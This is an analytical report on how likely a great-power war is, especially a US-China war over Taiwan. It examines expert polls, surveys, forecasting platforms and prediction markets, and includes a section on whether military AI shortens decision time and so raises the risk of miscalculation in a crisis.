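# The probability of war between great powers, and how military AI could speed up escalation

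## What counts as a great-power war and how a crisis escalates

A great power is a state with the military and economic strength to fight any other state. Every current list of great powers includes the United States and China, and most include Russia. A great-power war is one in which great powers fight each other directly, as Germany and Britain did in both world wars. Arming another state's enemy does not count, so sending weapons to Ukraine has not put the United States at war with Russia. The last great-power war is usually considered to have ended in 1945. But Chinese and American troops fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953, so if China was already a great power by then, the date is 1953.

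This report covers how likely another great-power war is, especially between the United States and China, and whether military use of artificial intelligence (AI) makes one more likely by leaving people less time to decide. Forecasters have estimated the probability, and so have scholars of international relations, in a poll that the magazine *Foreign Policy* reported. Answering either question clearly requires precise terms. For example, "a 20 per cent chance of conflict over Taiwan" doesn't specify who would fight, how many people would die, or by what date it would happen.

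### Five events, five probabilities

Talk of "conflict with China" can refer to any of these:

1. China uses force against Taiwan. A blockade would do, or a missile strike, or the seizure of a small outlying island.
2. China invades Taiwan, landing troops to take the main island.
3. US and Chinese forces fire on each other, anywhere, perhaps for less than an hour.
4. The United States and China fight a war, with sustained combat and heavy losses.
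5. One of the two uses a nuclear weapon against the other.

An invasion is one way China could use force against Taiwan, so it cannot be more probable than Chinese use of force of any kind. Likewise, a US-China war cannot be more probable than an exchange of fire between the two countries. Nuclear use is less probable than war, unless a nuclear strike comes without any earlier fighting.

The Taiwan events and the American ones are not logically linked in this way. The United States could stay out of a conflict over Taiwan. In *A Second Island Chain Strategy for Asia*, Kavanagh (2026) urges it to do so and to announce a clear policy of non-intervention, partly to lower the risk of war with China. US law obliges Washington to give Taiwan the means to defend itself (AP, *Why Taiwan and the South China Sea matter to the US and the world*, 2026), but that is much less than a promise to fight.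 President Trump has made contradictory statements on the matter, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' tracker *Confrontation Over Taiwan*. American and Chinese ships could also fire on each other in the South China Sea without any attack on Taiwan.

The chance of a US-China war over Taiwan is therefore the product of several chances. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 30 per cent chance that China uses force, a 50 per cent chance that US forces then fight, and a 50 per cent chance that the fighting then grows into a war. The chance of a war over Taiwan is then 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 7.5 per cent. An overall estimate must also include wars that start elsewhere. The second and third numbers are conditional probabilities, meaning that each is the chance of an event if the one before it has happened.

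Forecasts can differ widely depending on which event they cover. *Great power conflict*, a survey by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, cites two aggregated forecasts from 8 June 2023. One put the chance of a US-China war before 2035 at 17 per cent, and the other put the chance of at least 100 deaths in a conflict between China and Taiwan by 2050 at 68 per cent. Quoting the Taiwan figure as the risk of a US-China war would overstate the forecast for that war by a factor of four.

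Official statements need the same care. The Council on Foreign Relations relays an October 2026 Reuters report that US officials increasingly think an invasion unlikely before 2028. They cited the disruption from China's anti-corruption purges and Beijing's interest in Taiwan's 2028 election. That judgement does not rule out a blockade in 2027. The Taipei Times' *Strait war risk exaggerated* (2026) reports a broader claim by the US diplomat Michael DeSombre that investors overestimate the chance of any conflict across the Taiwan Strait by next year. However, he is an official with reasons to want calm markets.

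Taiwan and the South China Sea are the main flashpoints because Chinese claims there conflict with American commitments, and armed ships and aircraft operate nearby. China claims Taiwan, has not renounced force, and sends aircraft and ships around the island almost daily. The United States is Taiwan's main arms supplier, and in May 2026 President Xi Jinping warned Trump that mishandling the island could lead to confrontation, AP reported. In the South China Sea, Beijing claims sovereignty over nearly all the water, which puts it in conflict with the Philippines, a US treaty ally. AFP's *Why is the South China Sea a flashpoint for Asia* (2023) describes a typical episode in which Chinese coast guard vessels fired a water cannon at a Philippine resupply mission. In November 2026, Washington again called its commitment to defend the Philippines "ironclad" (Oliquino, 2026, *US reaffirms 'ironclad'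 defense commitment to Philippines amid China tensions*). Taiwan usually ranks as the more dangerous of the two, and Farley (2026) puts it first in *5 Places World War III Could Break Out in 2027*. He sees no obvious reason to expect an attack in 2027, but he worries that the conflict with Iran keeps drawing US forces and missiles away from Asia.

### When an incident becomes a war

Kinetic conflict means physical armed force between states, as opposed to cyberattacks, sanctions or threats. Most kinetic conflict is not war. Researchers most often use the definition of war from the Correlates of War Project, an academic effort to catalogue every war since 1816. Sarkees's *The COW Typology of War* gives that definition as sustained combat between organised armed forces that causes at least 1,000 battle-related deaths within twelve months. An inter-state war has recognised states on both sides.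 Only military deaths count towards the 1,000, so a bombardment that killed 5,000 civilians and 200 soldiers would not qualify as a war.

The Correlates of War Project's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)* records disputes below the threshold of war, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. *The Militarized Interstate Events (MIE) Codebook, 1816-2014* (Gibler and Miller, 2023) grades the single incidents that make up these disputes on a scale of hostility from 1 (no militarised action) through threat, display and use of force to 5 (war). *The Dyadic Militarized Interstate Disputes (MIDs) Dataset Version 3.0* (Maoz, Johnson and colleagues, 2019) also requires the act to be deliberate, overt and government-sanctioned, which matters a great deal for accidents.

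Suppose a Chinese coast guard cutter and an American destroyer collide at night near a disputed reef, and ten American sailors drown. This is not a war, because there is no sustained combat and only a hundredth of the required deaths. Whether it is even an incident depends on the cause. If the Chinese helmsman misjudged the distance, it is not an incident, because nobody meant to use force, and the ten deaths would not appear in the data. If the captain rammed the destroyer on orders from Beijing, it is a use of force, level 4, the same level as an air raid. If the captain rammed it without orders, the government did not authorize the force, and a coder would have to argue whether it counts. Washington might not know for days which of these had happened, and might put its Pacific forces on alert against China in the meantime. An alert is a display of force, so if the collision was an accident,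 the dispute would begin with the American response.

The number of deaths is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous a confrontation is. Gibler and Miller contrast the Cuban missile crisis, in which threats and a blockade could have led to a global war, with clashes in their data between armed forces over goats and mules that had strayed across a border.

Forecasting questions use still other definitions. 80,000 Hours lists one question about a war between the United States and Russia that requires 1,000 battle deaths. Another, about the next great-power war, covers any two of the ten largest military spenders and requires a formal declaration, occupied territory plus 250 casualties, or media reports that the two are "at war". A two-day sea battle off Taiwan with 400 American and Chinese deaths would probably count under the second definition but not meet a 1,000-death threshold.

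### Turning a long forecast into a yearly one

Forecasts also cover different periods, and a common yearly rate makes them easier to compare. Let P be the probability of at least one war in n years, and p the probability in any single year. If the risk is the same every year and one year's luck does not affect the next, the chance of getting through all n years without a war is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. That must equal 1 − P, which gives:

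p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

A 20 per cent chance over ten years is equivalent to about 2.2 per cent a year. Dividing 20 by ten gives 2 per cent, which is close enough here, but the error grows as the total probability rises. For example, 80,000 Hours uses a yearly risk of 2 per cent, a rough estimate based on the past five centuries, which gives a total risk of about 80 per cent over 80 years. Dividing that total by 80 would give 1 per cent a year, half the estimated rate.

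The formula converts the two forecasts of June 2023 to about 1.6 per cent a year for a US-China war and a little over 4 per cent a year for a deadly conflict between China and Taiwan. The second rate is about two and a half times the first. The original forecasts differed fourfold partly because the Taiwan forecast covered a longer period.

The risk of war is often not constant from year to year. If the US officials whom Reuters quoted are right, the danger of an invasion is low in 2027 and higher afterwards. If a ten-year risk of 20 per cent includes no risk in the first two years and is spread evenly over the other eight, it comes to about 2.8 per cent in each of those eight years. The yearly figure is an average, so it is useful for comparing forecasts but is a poor guide to the risk next year.

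### Escalation and the time to decide

Wars between great powers usually grow out of crises that escalate. *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 study from the American research institute RAND, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. Because thresholds depend on what the participants believe, one side can escalate without meaning to. In 1995, during NATO's air campaign against the Bosnian Serb army, planners chose cruise missiles for one target for purely practical reasons, but Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw the new weapon as a major escalation.

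Strategists often describe escalation as a ladder, and the American theorist Herman Kahn drew one with 44 rungs in 1965. *Dangerous Thresholds* makes the good point that climbing a ladder takes deliberate effort, whereas states can escalate without meaning to and usually find it harder to de-escalate than to escalate. It instead compares escalation to people picking their way down the side of a steep ravine, with the worst outcome at the bottom.

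The escalation timeline is the time a conflict takes to pass from one threshold to the next. It is easily confused with decision time, which is the time leaders or commanders have between a warning and the last moment they can usefully act. A naval stand-off might last three weeks, but a captain involved in it might have only ninety seconds to decide whether an approaching drone is armed. Decision time can also be very short at the nuclear level. *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, a paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), notes that Russia and the United States keep weapons ready to launch within minutes.

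A crisis can escalate in three ways, which differ in what the people responsible intended. In deliberate escalation, they knowingly cross a line, as Germany did when it began unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War, hoping to strangle the British war economy.

Inadvertent escalation happens when a state acts deliberately but does not realize that its action crosses a line for the other side. In 1950, for example, American-led United Nations forces advanced north through Korea after officials had considered and dismissed the possibility that China would intervene. China sent in its army, and the war went on for more than two years.

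Accidental escalation results from an act that no responsible leader intended. On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, an American U-2 reconnaissance pilot got lost near the North Pole and flew into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept the plane, and nuclear-armed American fighters took off to protect it. The pilot corrected course in time to avoid a clash, but the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev still asked Kennedy whether the flight was a provocation.

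The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) argues that truly inadvertent wars, including accidental ones, are rare and that history offers few conflicts that broke out without policymakers' authorisation. 80,000 Hours also expects that the next great-power war, if it comes, will more likely be started deliberately. This is a strong argument against scenarios in which a malfunction alone starts a world war. It is a much weaker argument against miscalculation, meaning a decision to use or threaten force that rests on a false belief about the other side's intentions, strength or resolve, because leaders can hold such beliefs when they authorise force. German leaders, for example, authorised the submarine campaign but badly misjudged how soon it would bring the United States into the war.

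### The argument about AI in four premises

The worry about military AI is that it could lead to miscalculation. SIPRI says that even AI with no connection to nuclear weapons may shorten the time for decisions in a crisis, which may increase that risk. The argument has four premises.

1. Military AI shortens decision time.
2. Less decision time makes miscalculation more likely.
3. Miscalculation can start a war between great powers, or widen one.
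4. Crises in which this matters will occur.

If all four hold, AI raises the probability of a great-power war, other things being equal. The premises contain no quantities, so they do not show how large the increase would be. A small rise in the danger of each crisis matters much more if serious crises come every year than if they come once in a generation. Even if one premise fails, AI could still make war more likely, because some dangers do not depend on haste. For example, SIPRI also discusses AI that helps a state find its rival's nuclear forces, which could tempt either side to strike first.

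The German and Korean cases support the third premise, at least for the widening of wars. The first premise is less obvious than it sounds. *Dangerous Thresholds* observed in 2008 that any technology that lets a force fight with more speed, range and lethality also lets it cross thresholds faster. This can shorten the escalation timeline, but decision time also depends on how early a warning comes and how long people need to make sense of it. Software that did a staff's two hours of analysis in five minutes could in principle give a leader most of those two hours back.

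## The Foreign Policy poll of international relations scholars

The poll in *Foreign Policy* comes from the Teaching, Research and International Policy (TRIP) Project at William & Mary, a university in Virginia. TRIP has surveyed scholars of international relations since 2004. Its early surveys dealt mostly with the discipline itself, including the ranking of journals and departments, according to Duck of Minerva's *Of Polls and Public Engagement in International Relations*, a post on a blog for the field. In 2014 TRIP added "snap polls", short questionnaires on current events that usually stay open for a few days. *Foreign Policy* co-sponsored the one held that autumn, HuffPost reported. The TRIP Project lists many later articles in the magazine that draw on its polls, with titles such as *Poll: Will China Attack Taiwan?*

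TRIP tries to contact every international relations scholar in the United States rather than drawing a random sample. It counts anyone who works in a political science department or professional school at an American college or university and teaches or studies issues that cross borders, so the polls include specialists in refugee law as well as specialists in the Chinese navy. According to the TRIP Project's *Snap Polls* page, the response rate fell from about 33 per cent in autumn 2014 to about 14 per cent in spring 2025, and was only 7.5 per cent for one poll in July 2024.

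### The 2025 estimate

Peterson, Powers and Tierney (2025), in *TRIP Snap Poll 22 Report*, give the results of the poll, which ran from 29 April to 8 May 2025. Of the 5,332 scholars they contacted, 726 answered at least one question. One question was "How likely is war between the United States and China over the next decade?" The mean answer was 28.67 on a slider from 0 to 100, compared with 19.96 for a war with Russia.

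If the risk is the same every year, these figures come to about 3.3 per cent a year for China and 2.2 per cent for Russia. The figure for China is twice the yearly rate implied by the June 2023 forecast that 80,000 Hours cites.

The question did not define war. A scholar who would count a day of shooting between two destroyers as war should give a higher number than one who sets the threshold at 1,000 battle deaths, and the mean combines both kinds of answer. The question also did not limit the war to one over Taiwan.

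The poll also asked what the United States should do if China used force against Taiwan within a year. Only 12 per cent chose direct military operations against Chinese forces, while 62 per cent would send US forces to the region. Because the question asked for advice, a scholar could oppose fighting for Taiwan and still expect Washington to do it.

### One question asked in two ways

The most useful part of the 2025 poll for judging the 28.67 is an experiment on a different question, whether China would use military force against Taiwan's territory or armed forces in the next year. TRIP gave 350 respondents a choice of "yes", "no" and "do not know", and gave the other 376 a slider.

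Of the 345 people who answered the multiple-choice version, 5 per cent said yes, 59 per cent said no and 36 per cent did not know. The mean answer on the slider was 30.

These results do not strictly contradict each other, because the 5 per cent is the share of scholars who answered yes, not their estimate of the risk. If all 345 had thought the chance of an attack was 30 per cent, they could all sensibly have answered no.

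The 30 per cent figure is also hard to take at face value. It covers only one year, yet it is slightly higher than the same poll's figure for a US-China war within ten years. A risk of 30 per cent a year, if it lasted, would make an attack on Taiwan about 97 per cent likely within a decade. A scholar could avoid that conclusion by believing that the danger was unusually high in 2025 and would soon fall, but it seems unlikely that many did, given how few in the other group expected an attack.

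A better explanation is that a slider has no option for "I don't know", and people who have no idea tend to put it in the middle. Suppose that 36 per cent of the slider group had no idea, as in the other group, and that they all chose 50. Their answers would account for 18 points of the overall mean of 30, and everyone else would have averaged about 19.

Peterson and colleagues give only the mean, so the number of people who chose exactly 50 is unknown. In an earlier TRIP poll, answers did cluster at the midpoint. In March 2022, Entringer Garcia Blanes, Peterson and colleagues asked scholars how likely Ukraine and Sweden were to join NATO within five years, on a scale from 0 to 10 (*TRIP Snap Poll 17 Report*, 2022). For Ukraine, 44 people chose 4, 95 chose 5 and 11 chose 6. For Sweden, the numbers were 51, 187 and 85. Some of the people who chose 5 must have meant an even chance, but it is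 hard to see why so many more scholars would think the chance was exactly even than slightly lower or higher.

The same poll also recorded fewer answers for less likely events, which could have raised the means. TRIP recorded 855 answers on the chance that Russia would deliberately bombard Ukrainian cities, but only 608 on the chance that it would use nuclear weapons against NATO countries. A question about a conventional Russian attack on NATO countries got 750 answers. The same question got 843 when TRIP added that NATO had imposed a no-fly zone over Ukraine, which made the attack seem much more likely. Perhaps some people who meant zero left the marker at zero and the software recorded no answer, or perhaps they skipped questions that seemed far-fetched. Either way, the mean would lose some of its lowest answers and come out too high. It is unclear whether this happened in 2025, because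 the report does not give the number of answers to the slider questions.

Correcting for respondents who answered 50 per cent to mean "I don't know" could greatly lower the average estimate of the chance of war over ten years. If a fifth of respondents did this, the rest averaged about 23 per cent, or 2.6 per cent a year. If 36 per cent did, the rest averaged about 17 per cent, or 1.8 per cent a year. The 36 per cent figure is probably too high, at least for Russia. It would mean that the other respondents' average for Russia was only 3 per cent over ten years, which is very low for a state that was then fighting a war on NATO's border.

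The order of the questions seems to matter less than the type of answer. In March 2022, TRIP asked half the sample the Taiwan question before two related questions and the other half after them. In one half 8.6 per cent said yes, and in the other 5.7 per cent did, a gap that chance could explain.

### Mean and median

Even without the people who have no idea, a mean can be far from what a typical respondent thinks. If 90 people put the chance of war at 5 per cent and ten put it at 90 per cent, the mean is 13.5 per cent, although nobody gave an answer close to that. The median, the middle answer when the answers are sorted, is 5 per cent.

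Estimates of unlikely events usually have this lopsided shape, because they can't go below zero but can go far above it. For example, Milner, Peterson and colleagues (2020), in *Future of the International Order Survey (FIOS)*, asked scholars in 17 countries about the risk of a US-China war within five years. They ran the survey for Princeton, Georgetown and William & Mary, and *Foreign Policy* published some of the results. On a scale from 0 to 100, 65 per cent of the 1,627 people who answered chose a number below 20, and 10 per cent chose 40 or more. The median was therefore below 20. If the 2025 answers had a similar shape, the typical scholar put the ten-year risk below 28.67, perhaps well below.

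But the median can also mislead. In the example, it would stay at 5 per cent whether the ten pessimists said 6 or 90. If those ten are the only people who have studied the Chinese navy, the median discards the most valuable information in the poll. The mean keeps that information, but it also gives full weight to every careless or confused answer.

The median does not fully solve the problem of "I don't know" answers either. In the Taiwan example, if 36 per cent of the answers were 50, the median would move from about the middle of those leaning towards "no" to near the top of that group. With the full spread of answers, a reader could look for the spike at 50 and judge the rest separately.

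### Has the estimate risen since 2014?

TRIP also asked the ten-year war question in autumn 2014, on a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 meant war would definitely occur. The results are hard to interpret because *TRIP Snap Poll III* (Maliniak, Peterson and colleagues, 2015) prints the same table under two war questions, both worded as if about China, though one must have been about Russia. The table also gives a total of 1,345 answers, but its rows add up to only 709.

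Calculated from the table, the mean answer is 1.9 and the median is 1. Just over half of the respondents chose 0 or 1. A tenth chose 5 or more, and their answers contribute almost a third of the mean.

It is unclear whether the table describes China or Russia, but two other accounts of the poll say that scholars thought war with China less likely than war with Russia. RealClearWorld's *Prospects for a U.S.-Russia War?* (2015) carries an extract from an essay on the results, which adds that scholars thought war with either country unlikely. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Our Survey Says…* (2015), a note from the foundation that paid for the poll, gives the same order. The mean for China was therefore 1.9 if the table describes China, and lower if it describes Russia. This is at most about 19 out of 100, compared with 28.67 in 2025.

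The apparent rise of ten points or more may partly reflect differences between the two polls. They used different scales, and someone who thinks the chance is 3 per cent has to round to 0 or 1 on the older one. The share of scholars who replied also fell by more than half between the polls.

AllMind's *IR Experts Give Trump’s Second Term Very Low Marks*, an automated summary of the magazine's 2025 article, puts the 2022 means at 24 per cent for China and 32 per cent for Russia. TRIP ran a longer survey that year, according to the TRIP Project's *Faculty Surveys* page, so the numbers may well come from there. But the summary is a weaker source, and it calls Trump's second term "hypothetical", so it is unwise to rely on it heavily.

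The evidence for a change in the order of the two countries is stronger than the evidence for a change in the level. Scholars put Russia ahead of China in 2014 and China ahead of Russia in 2025. They used the same scale for both countries within each poll, so a change of scale between polls cannot easily explain the reversal. If the 2022 figures are right, most of the reversal came from a 12-point fall for Russia, while China rose by five points.

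The Taiwan results can be compared more directly, because TRIP has asked the one-year question three times in identical words. *TRIP Snap Poll 16 Report* (Hendrix, Macdonald and colleagues, 2022) contains the earliest results.

| When TRIP asked whether China would use force against Taiwan within a year | Yes | No | Do not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 to January 2022 | 11% | 69% | 21% |
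| March 2022 | 7% | 71% | 22% |
| April to May 2025 | 5% | 59% | 36% |

The share of scholars who expected an attack fell by half, while the share who did not know grew by 15 percentage points. If 15 per cent of respondents to a slider question move from around 15 to 50 because they are no longer sure, the mean rises by about five points, even though nobody has become convinced that war is coming. The reported rise for a US-China war between 2022 and 2025 was that large. The match could be a coincidence, since the table concerns a different question, but a five-point rise is weak evidence of growing alarm because uncertainty alone could produce it.

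### Who answers

Few of the respondents mainly study East Asia. In the 2025 poll, 54 of the 703 people who named a main region of study chose it, or 8 per cent. Only 26.5 per cent worked mainly on international security. The others included specialists in trade, human rights, development and the European Union.

A sample with more East Asia specialists would probably have given lower estimates of the risk of war. In March 2022, TRIP broke down the answers to its Taiwan question by region of expertise. Of the 170 East Asia specialists, 82 per cent said there would be no attack, compared with 68 per cent of other scholars. Only 4 per cent said there would be one, half the rate among other scholars, and the specialists were much less likely to say they did not know. If people who don't know do tend to answer 50 on the slider, a sample of specialists would contain fewer 50s.

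Respondents' party loyalties may also have affected their answers. Two thirds of those who answered the question on party in 2025 called themselves Democrats, and 22 people, or 3 per cent, called themselves Republicans. TRIP asked everyone to set their political views aside, and 95 per cent then rated Trump's foreign policy as poor or very poor. In the same poll, 64 per cent said that his handling of the war in Ukraine would make a Chinese attack on Taiwan more likely over the next two years. They may be right, but people who think badly of a president may also overestimate the danger of war under that president. The poll included too few Republicans for a useful comparison.

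The scholars who did not reply may also have differed from those who did. Peterson and colleagues compared respondents with the whole profession by gender, academic rank and type of university. Full professors were somewhat over-represented, at 45 per cent of respondents against 39 per cent of the profession, while the mix of university types was close to that of the profession. This comparison cannot show whether scholars who worry about war are more likely to answer a poll about it. TRIP's margin of error for the 2014 poll, about two points, does not account for that possibility either, because it covers only random sampling error.

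### The Iran war and the risk to Taiwan

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began air attacks on Iran. TRIP opened a poll three days later and closed it on 5 March. *TRIP Snap Poll 24 Report* (Entringer Garcia Blanes, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) is based on answers from 949 of the 6,088 scholars contacted, a slightly higher response rate than in 2025.

The pollsters asked scholars how the war would affect the likelihood that China uses force against Taiwan. For the next year, 31 per cent expected the war to increase the likelihood, 8 per cent expected a decrease and 48 per cent expected no effect. For the next five years, 45 per cent expected an increase, 5 per cent a decrease and 35 per cent no effect.

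Most scholars who expected a change expected one for the worse, which fits Farley's worry about US forces and missiles leaving Asia. It is less clear why more scholars expected an effect over five years than over one, since ships can sail back within weeks. One reason may be that missile stocks take much longer to rebuild. Another may be that many scholars think an attack within a year is so unlikely that a distant war couldn't change the likelihood much.

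The poll recorded only the direction of change, so someone who thinks the risk rose from 1 per cent to 1.1 per cent gives the same answer as someone who thinks it doubled. TRIP did not ask how likely an attack was, or repeat the ten-year question about war with China, so these answers cannot be used to update the 28.67 figure. The scholars also replied within a week of the first strikes, before anyone could know how long the war would last. Of those scholars, 86 per cent opposed the decision to attack, which may have made them more likely to expect bad consequences.

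### How good the scholars' predictions have been

TRIP has twice polled scholars about a possible Russian attack on Ukraine shortly before one happened. The scholars predicted badly in 2014 and fairly well in 2022.

The first snap poll ran from 24 to 27 February 2014 and asked whether Russian forces would intervene in response to the political crisis in Ukraine. Only 14 per cent of 905 scholars said yes. According to Good Authority's *Who predicted Russia’s military intervention?*, Russian forces controlled the airport at Sevastopol, in Crimea, on 28 February.

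The poll that ran from 16 December 2021 to 31 January 2022 asked whether Russia would, within a year, use force against Ukrainian troops or in parts of Ukraine where it was not already operating. Hendrix and colleagues report that 56 per cent said yes, 20 per cent said no and 24 per cent did not know. Russia launched its full-scale invasion on 24 February 2022.

That is a much better result, but the question was also easier. *Poll* (Entringer Garcia Blanes, Powers and colleagues, 2022) noted in *Foreign Policy* at the time that more than 100,000 Russian troops were near the border and that President Biden had publicly predicted Russia would act. *Data on IR scholars and their views on Russia/Ukraine*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objects that the question did not ask about a full-scale invasion, so a yes could have meant a much smaller operation of the kind many people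 then expected. The objection is fair. The 56 per cent should count as a correct forecast that Russia would use force, but the share who foresaw an attempt to take Kyiv is unknown.

In those answers, scholars with deep expertise in international security were right more often than their colleagues (62 per cent against 51), but experts on Russia and Eastern Europe were barely ahead of everyone else (60 per cent against 58). The shortage of East Asia specialists in the 2025 poll may therefore be a smaller weakness than it seems. Regional specialists did do better on Taiwan in 2022, when they were the most confident that China would not attack within the year, and it did not. But predicting that nothing will happen in a given year is usually safe, and the scholars who predicted the same about Crimea were wrong within days.

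None of these cases tests a ten-year forecast of war between great powers. The only such forecast whose period has ended is the one from autumn 2014, which ran to autumn 2024. The United States fought neither China nor Russia in that decade. That was the likely outcome whether the true risk was 19 per cent or 2 per cent, so it is very weak evidence about whether the scholars' mean was too high.

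## Other expert surveys, forecasting platforms and prediction markets

### Shares and probabilities

TRIP asked scholars for a probability in its ten-year war question. Other surveys usually ask people whether they expect an event or think it likely, then publish the share who do. That share is not the probability of the event and can differ greatly from it.

If 40 out of 100 experts expect a war within ten years, the average estimate across all 100 could be anywhere from about 20 to about 70 per cent, assuming that experts say they expect a war whenever they put the chance above 50 per cent. For example, if those 40 put the chance at 55 per cent and the other 60 put it at 5 per cent, the average is 25 per cent. If the 40 put it at 95 per cent and the others at 45 per cent, the average is 65 per cent.

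The share of experts who expect a war can also change much more than their average estimate of its probability. If 15 out of 100 experts raise their estimates from 45 to 55 per cent, the share rises by 15 percentage points, but the average rises by only 1.5.

### World war and Taiwan over ten years

Every year the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, surveys strategists and professional forecasters of world affairs. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 447 people from 72 countries, about half of them US citizens, surveyed in November and December 2025. More than 40 per cent expected another world war, meaning a conflict among great powers on several fronts, within ten years. Seventy per cent agreed that China would try to take Taiwan by force in the same period.

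A world war in this sense differs from a US-China war, because a war between Russia and NATO might qualify, while a US-China war confined to the waters around Taiwan might not. Of those who expected a world war, 43 per cent, or about one in six of all respondents, thought it would probably start over Taiwan or in the East or South China Sea. Another 25 per cent chose Eastern Europe and 13 per cent the Middle East.

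The Taiwan result rose from 50 per cent in the 2024 survey to 65 per cent in the next, *Welcome to 2035* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2025), which was based on 357 responses from late 2024. But the share who strongly agreed was 15 per cent in both, so the whole rise came from people who only somewhat agreed. Many of them may have moved from just below an even chance to just above it. The latest survey is better evidence of growing alarm, because the share who strongly agreed rose to 21 per cent. The share expecting a world war hardly changed between the last two surveys, the only ones to include the question.

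Many respondents also seem to think that China could attack Taiwan without starting a world war. In late 2024, 65 per cent of all respondents expected an attempt on Taiwan. Among those who expected a world war, the figure was 79 per cent, so it must have been about 56 per cent among the rest.

Aylward and colleagues also mention an actual probability estimate by the historian and former diplomat Philip Zelikow, who in 2024 put the chance of "worldwide warfare" at 20 to 30 per cent. With that estimate, he could still have answered no to the Atlantic Council's question.

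### What China specialists expect

Specialists on Taiwan and the Chinese military seem much less worried. *Will the U.S. go to war over Taiwan?* (Kavanagh, 2025) reports a survey by Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours a more restrained US foreign policy. In early 2025 the think tank contacted 162 US-based experts, found through congressional commission testimony, journal articles and the Asia programmes of think tanks and universities. Of the 51 who replied, about 85 per cent called a Chinese invasion within five years unlikely or very unlikely, and none called it very likely.

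This conflicts with the Atlantic Council's 70 per cent less than it seems to. The Atlantic Council's statement covered ten years rather than five, and taking Taiwan "by force" could include a blockade. Even if both surveys had asked about the same event, a 55 per cent chance over ten years, at a constant yearly risk, means a 33 per cent chance over five. An expert who held that view could agree with the Atlantic Council's statement and also tell Defense Priorities that an invasion was unlikely. The choice of experts probably matters as well, since East Asia specialists were also the calmer group in TRIP's 2022 poll.

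The survey is most useful on what the United States would do, the second link in the chain from an attack on Taiwan to a US-China war. Almost 90 per cent of respondents thought it unlikely that Washington would stay out completely if China invaded but left US bases alone. They split fairly evenly between expecting US forces to fight, expecting only weapons and other aid, and thinking either was likely. About 30 per cent thought China would probably strike US bases in Japan first, and 20 per cent said the same of Guam. Such a strike would make it very hard for a president to stay out, but only a minority expected one in each place, so the answers leave room for a war over Taiwan without American troops. Kavanagh argues for keeping American troops out, but the even split gives little support to a prediction that Washington would do so.

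China also has options other than invading Taiwan. In an earlier survey by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, Lin, Hart and colleagues found that US and Taiwanese experts thought a quarantine or blockade more likely than an invasion over five years. Most thought China could carry out a blockade but doubted it could invade effectively.

*Surveying the Experts* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026) reports a December 2025 CSIS survey of 79 former US officials and China experts. Forty-one per cent thought the risk of a US-China conflict over Taiwan in the next three years was higher than it had been a year earlier, 24 per cent thought it was lower, and the rest saw no change. Like TRIP's question about the Iran war, this question measures only the direction of change.

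Only 13 per cent of respondents thought that President Xi's purges of senior officers, often cited as a reason for optimism, had damaged the armed forces enough to prevent a major use of force within two years. Some analysts have since given the purges more weight. Improve the News' *Will There be a Military Crisis in the Taiwan Strait in 2026?* quotes the China analyst Amanda Hsiao, who argued in March 2026 that the leadership had in effect set aside an invasion for at least two years.

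### An even chance of a crisis

For its *Preventive Priorities Survey 2026* (Stares, 2025), the Council on Foreign Relations sent a list of thirty possible conflicts to a broader group of about 15,000 officials, academics and other experts in November 2025. About 620 replied, or 4 per cent. They rated the likelihood of each conflict in 2026 as low, moderate or high, with moderate defined as an even chance.

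The likelihood of a severe crisis over Taiwan involving the United States was rated moderate. The item describes a crisis caused by Chinese military, economic and political pressure, which could happen without any fighting, so the rating is not an estimate of the likelihood of war.

The scale is also too coarse to take "an even chance" literally. Respondents who thought the chance was 30 per cent had to round it up or down. Overall, respondents rated 28 of the 30 conflicts as moderate or high, including armed clashes between Russia and a NATO member. It seems more plausible that many used "moderate" to mean "worrying" than that they thought nearly every conflict on the list was at least as likely as not within a year.

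The same respondents gave a low rating to an armed confrontation in the South China Sea involving China, the United States and its allies. But in the CSIS survey, 43 per cent named that sea as the most likely place for Chinese military escalation in 2026, ahead of the Taiwan Strait at 33 per cent. The two results are compatible because the CSIS question covered Chinese escalation against anyone, including accidents. Lin and colleagues suggest that China may see the Philippines as a weaker opponent than Taiwan, and that fighting there is less likely to become an intense war.

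### A Chinese forecast

Most of these specialists are based in the United States. Yan Xuetong, an international relations scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, expects intense rivalry but little risk of direct war by 2035. Yan (2026), in *China-U.S. relations in 2035 according to Yan Xuetong*, argues that both sides will become more cautious as China's forces catch up further with those of the United States. He also thinks states of similar strength tend to copy each other's strategies and so misread each other less. His main historical example is the Cold War, which he considers more dangerous in its early years than after the two sides reached a rough balance.

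The argument is plausible for the end of the decade but much weaker for the years before then. Yan says that Trump's economic pressure risks escalating into military conflict while the gap in power remains large. A leader who expects the balance to shift might also prefer to fight before it does. Yan doesn't mention Taiwan in his case for a low risk of war, and he gives no percentage that anyone could score. He judged 82.3 per cent of his earlier predictions, which ran to 2023, to be accurate, but that is his own assessment. A professor in Beijing would also find it hard to publish a forecast that China was likely to start a war.

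### How platforms combine and score forecasts

Forecasting platforms ask many people for probabilities, let them update at any time, and combine the answers. The RAND Forecasting Initiative used an average. In an example from *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) about using crowdsourced forecasting to “augment collective intelligence”*, by ARLIS, the University of Maryland laboratory that ran the initiative's predecessor, three people answer 80, 65 and 90 per cent, and their consensus is about 78 per cent. Metaculus, a website where people forecast for points, shows a median, so a few extreme answers have little effect, and gives more weight to recent forecasts.

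On Polymarket, people bet money instead. In its market *Will China invade Taiwan by end of 2026?*, a "yes" share pays $1 if the invasion happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 7 cents would imply a 7 per cent chance of invasion. Traders who think the true chance is 2 per cent can buy "no" shares, which pushes the "yes" price down. Someone with $100,000 to bet has far more influence over the price than someone with $10, whether or not they know more.

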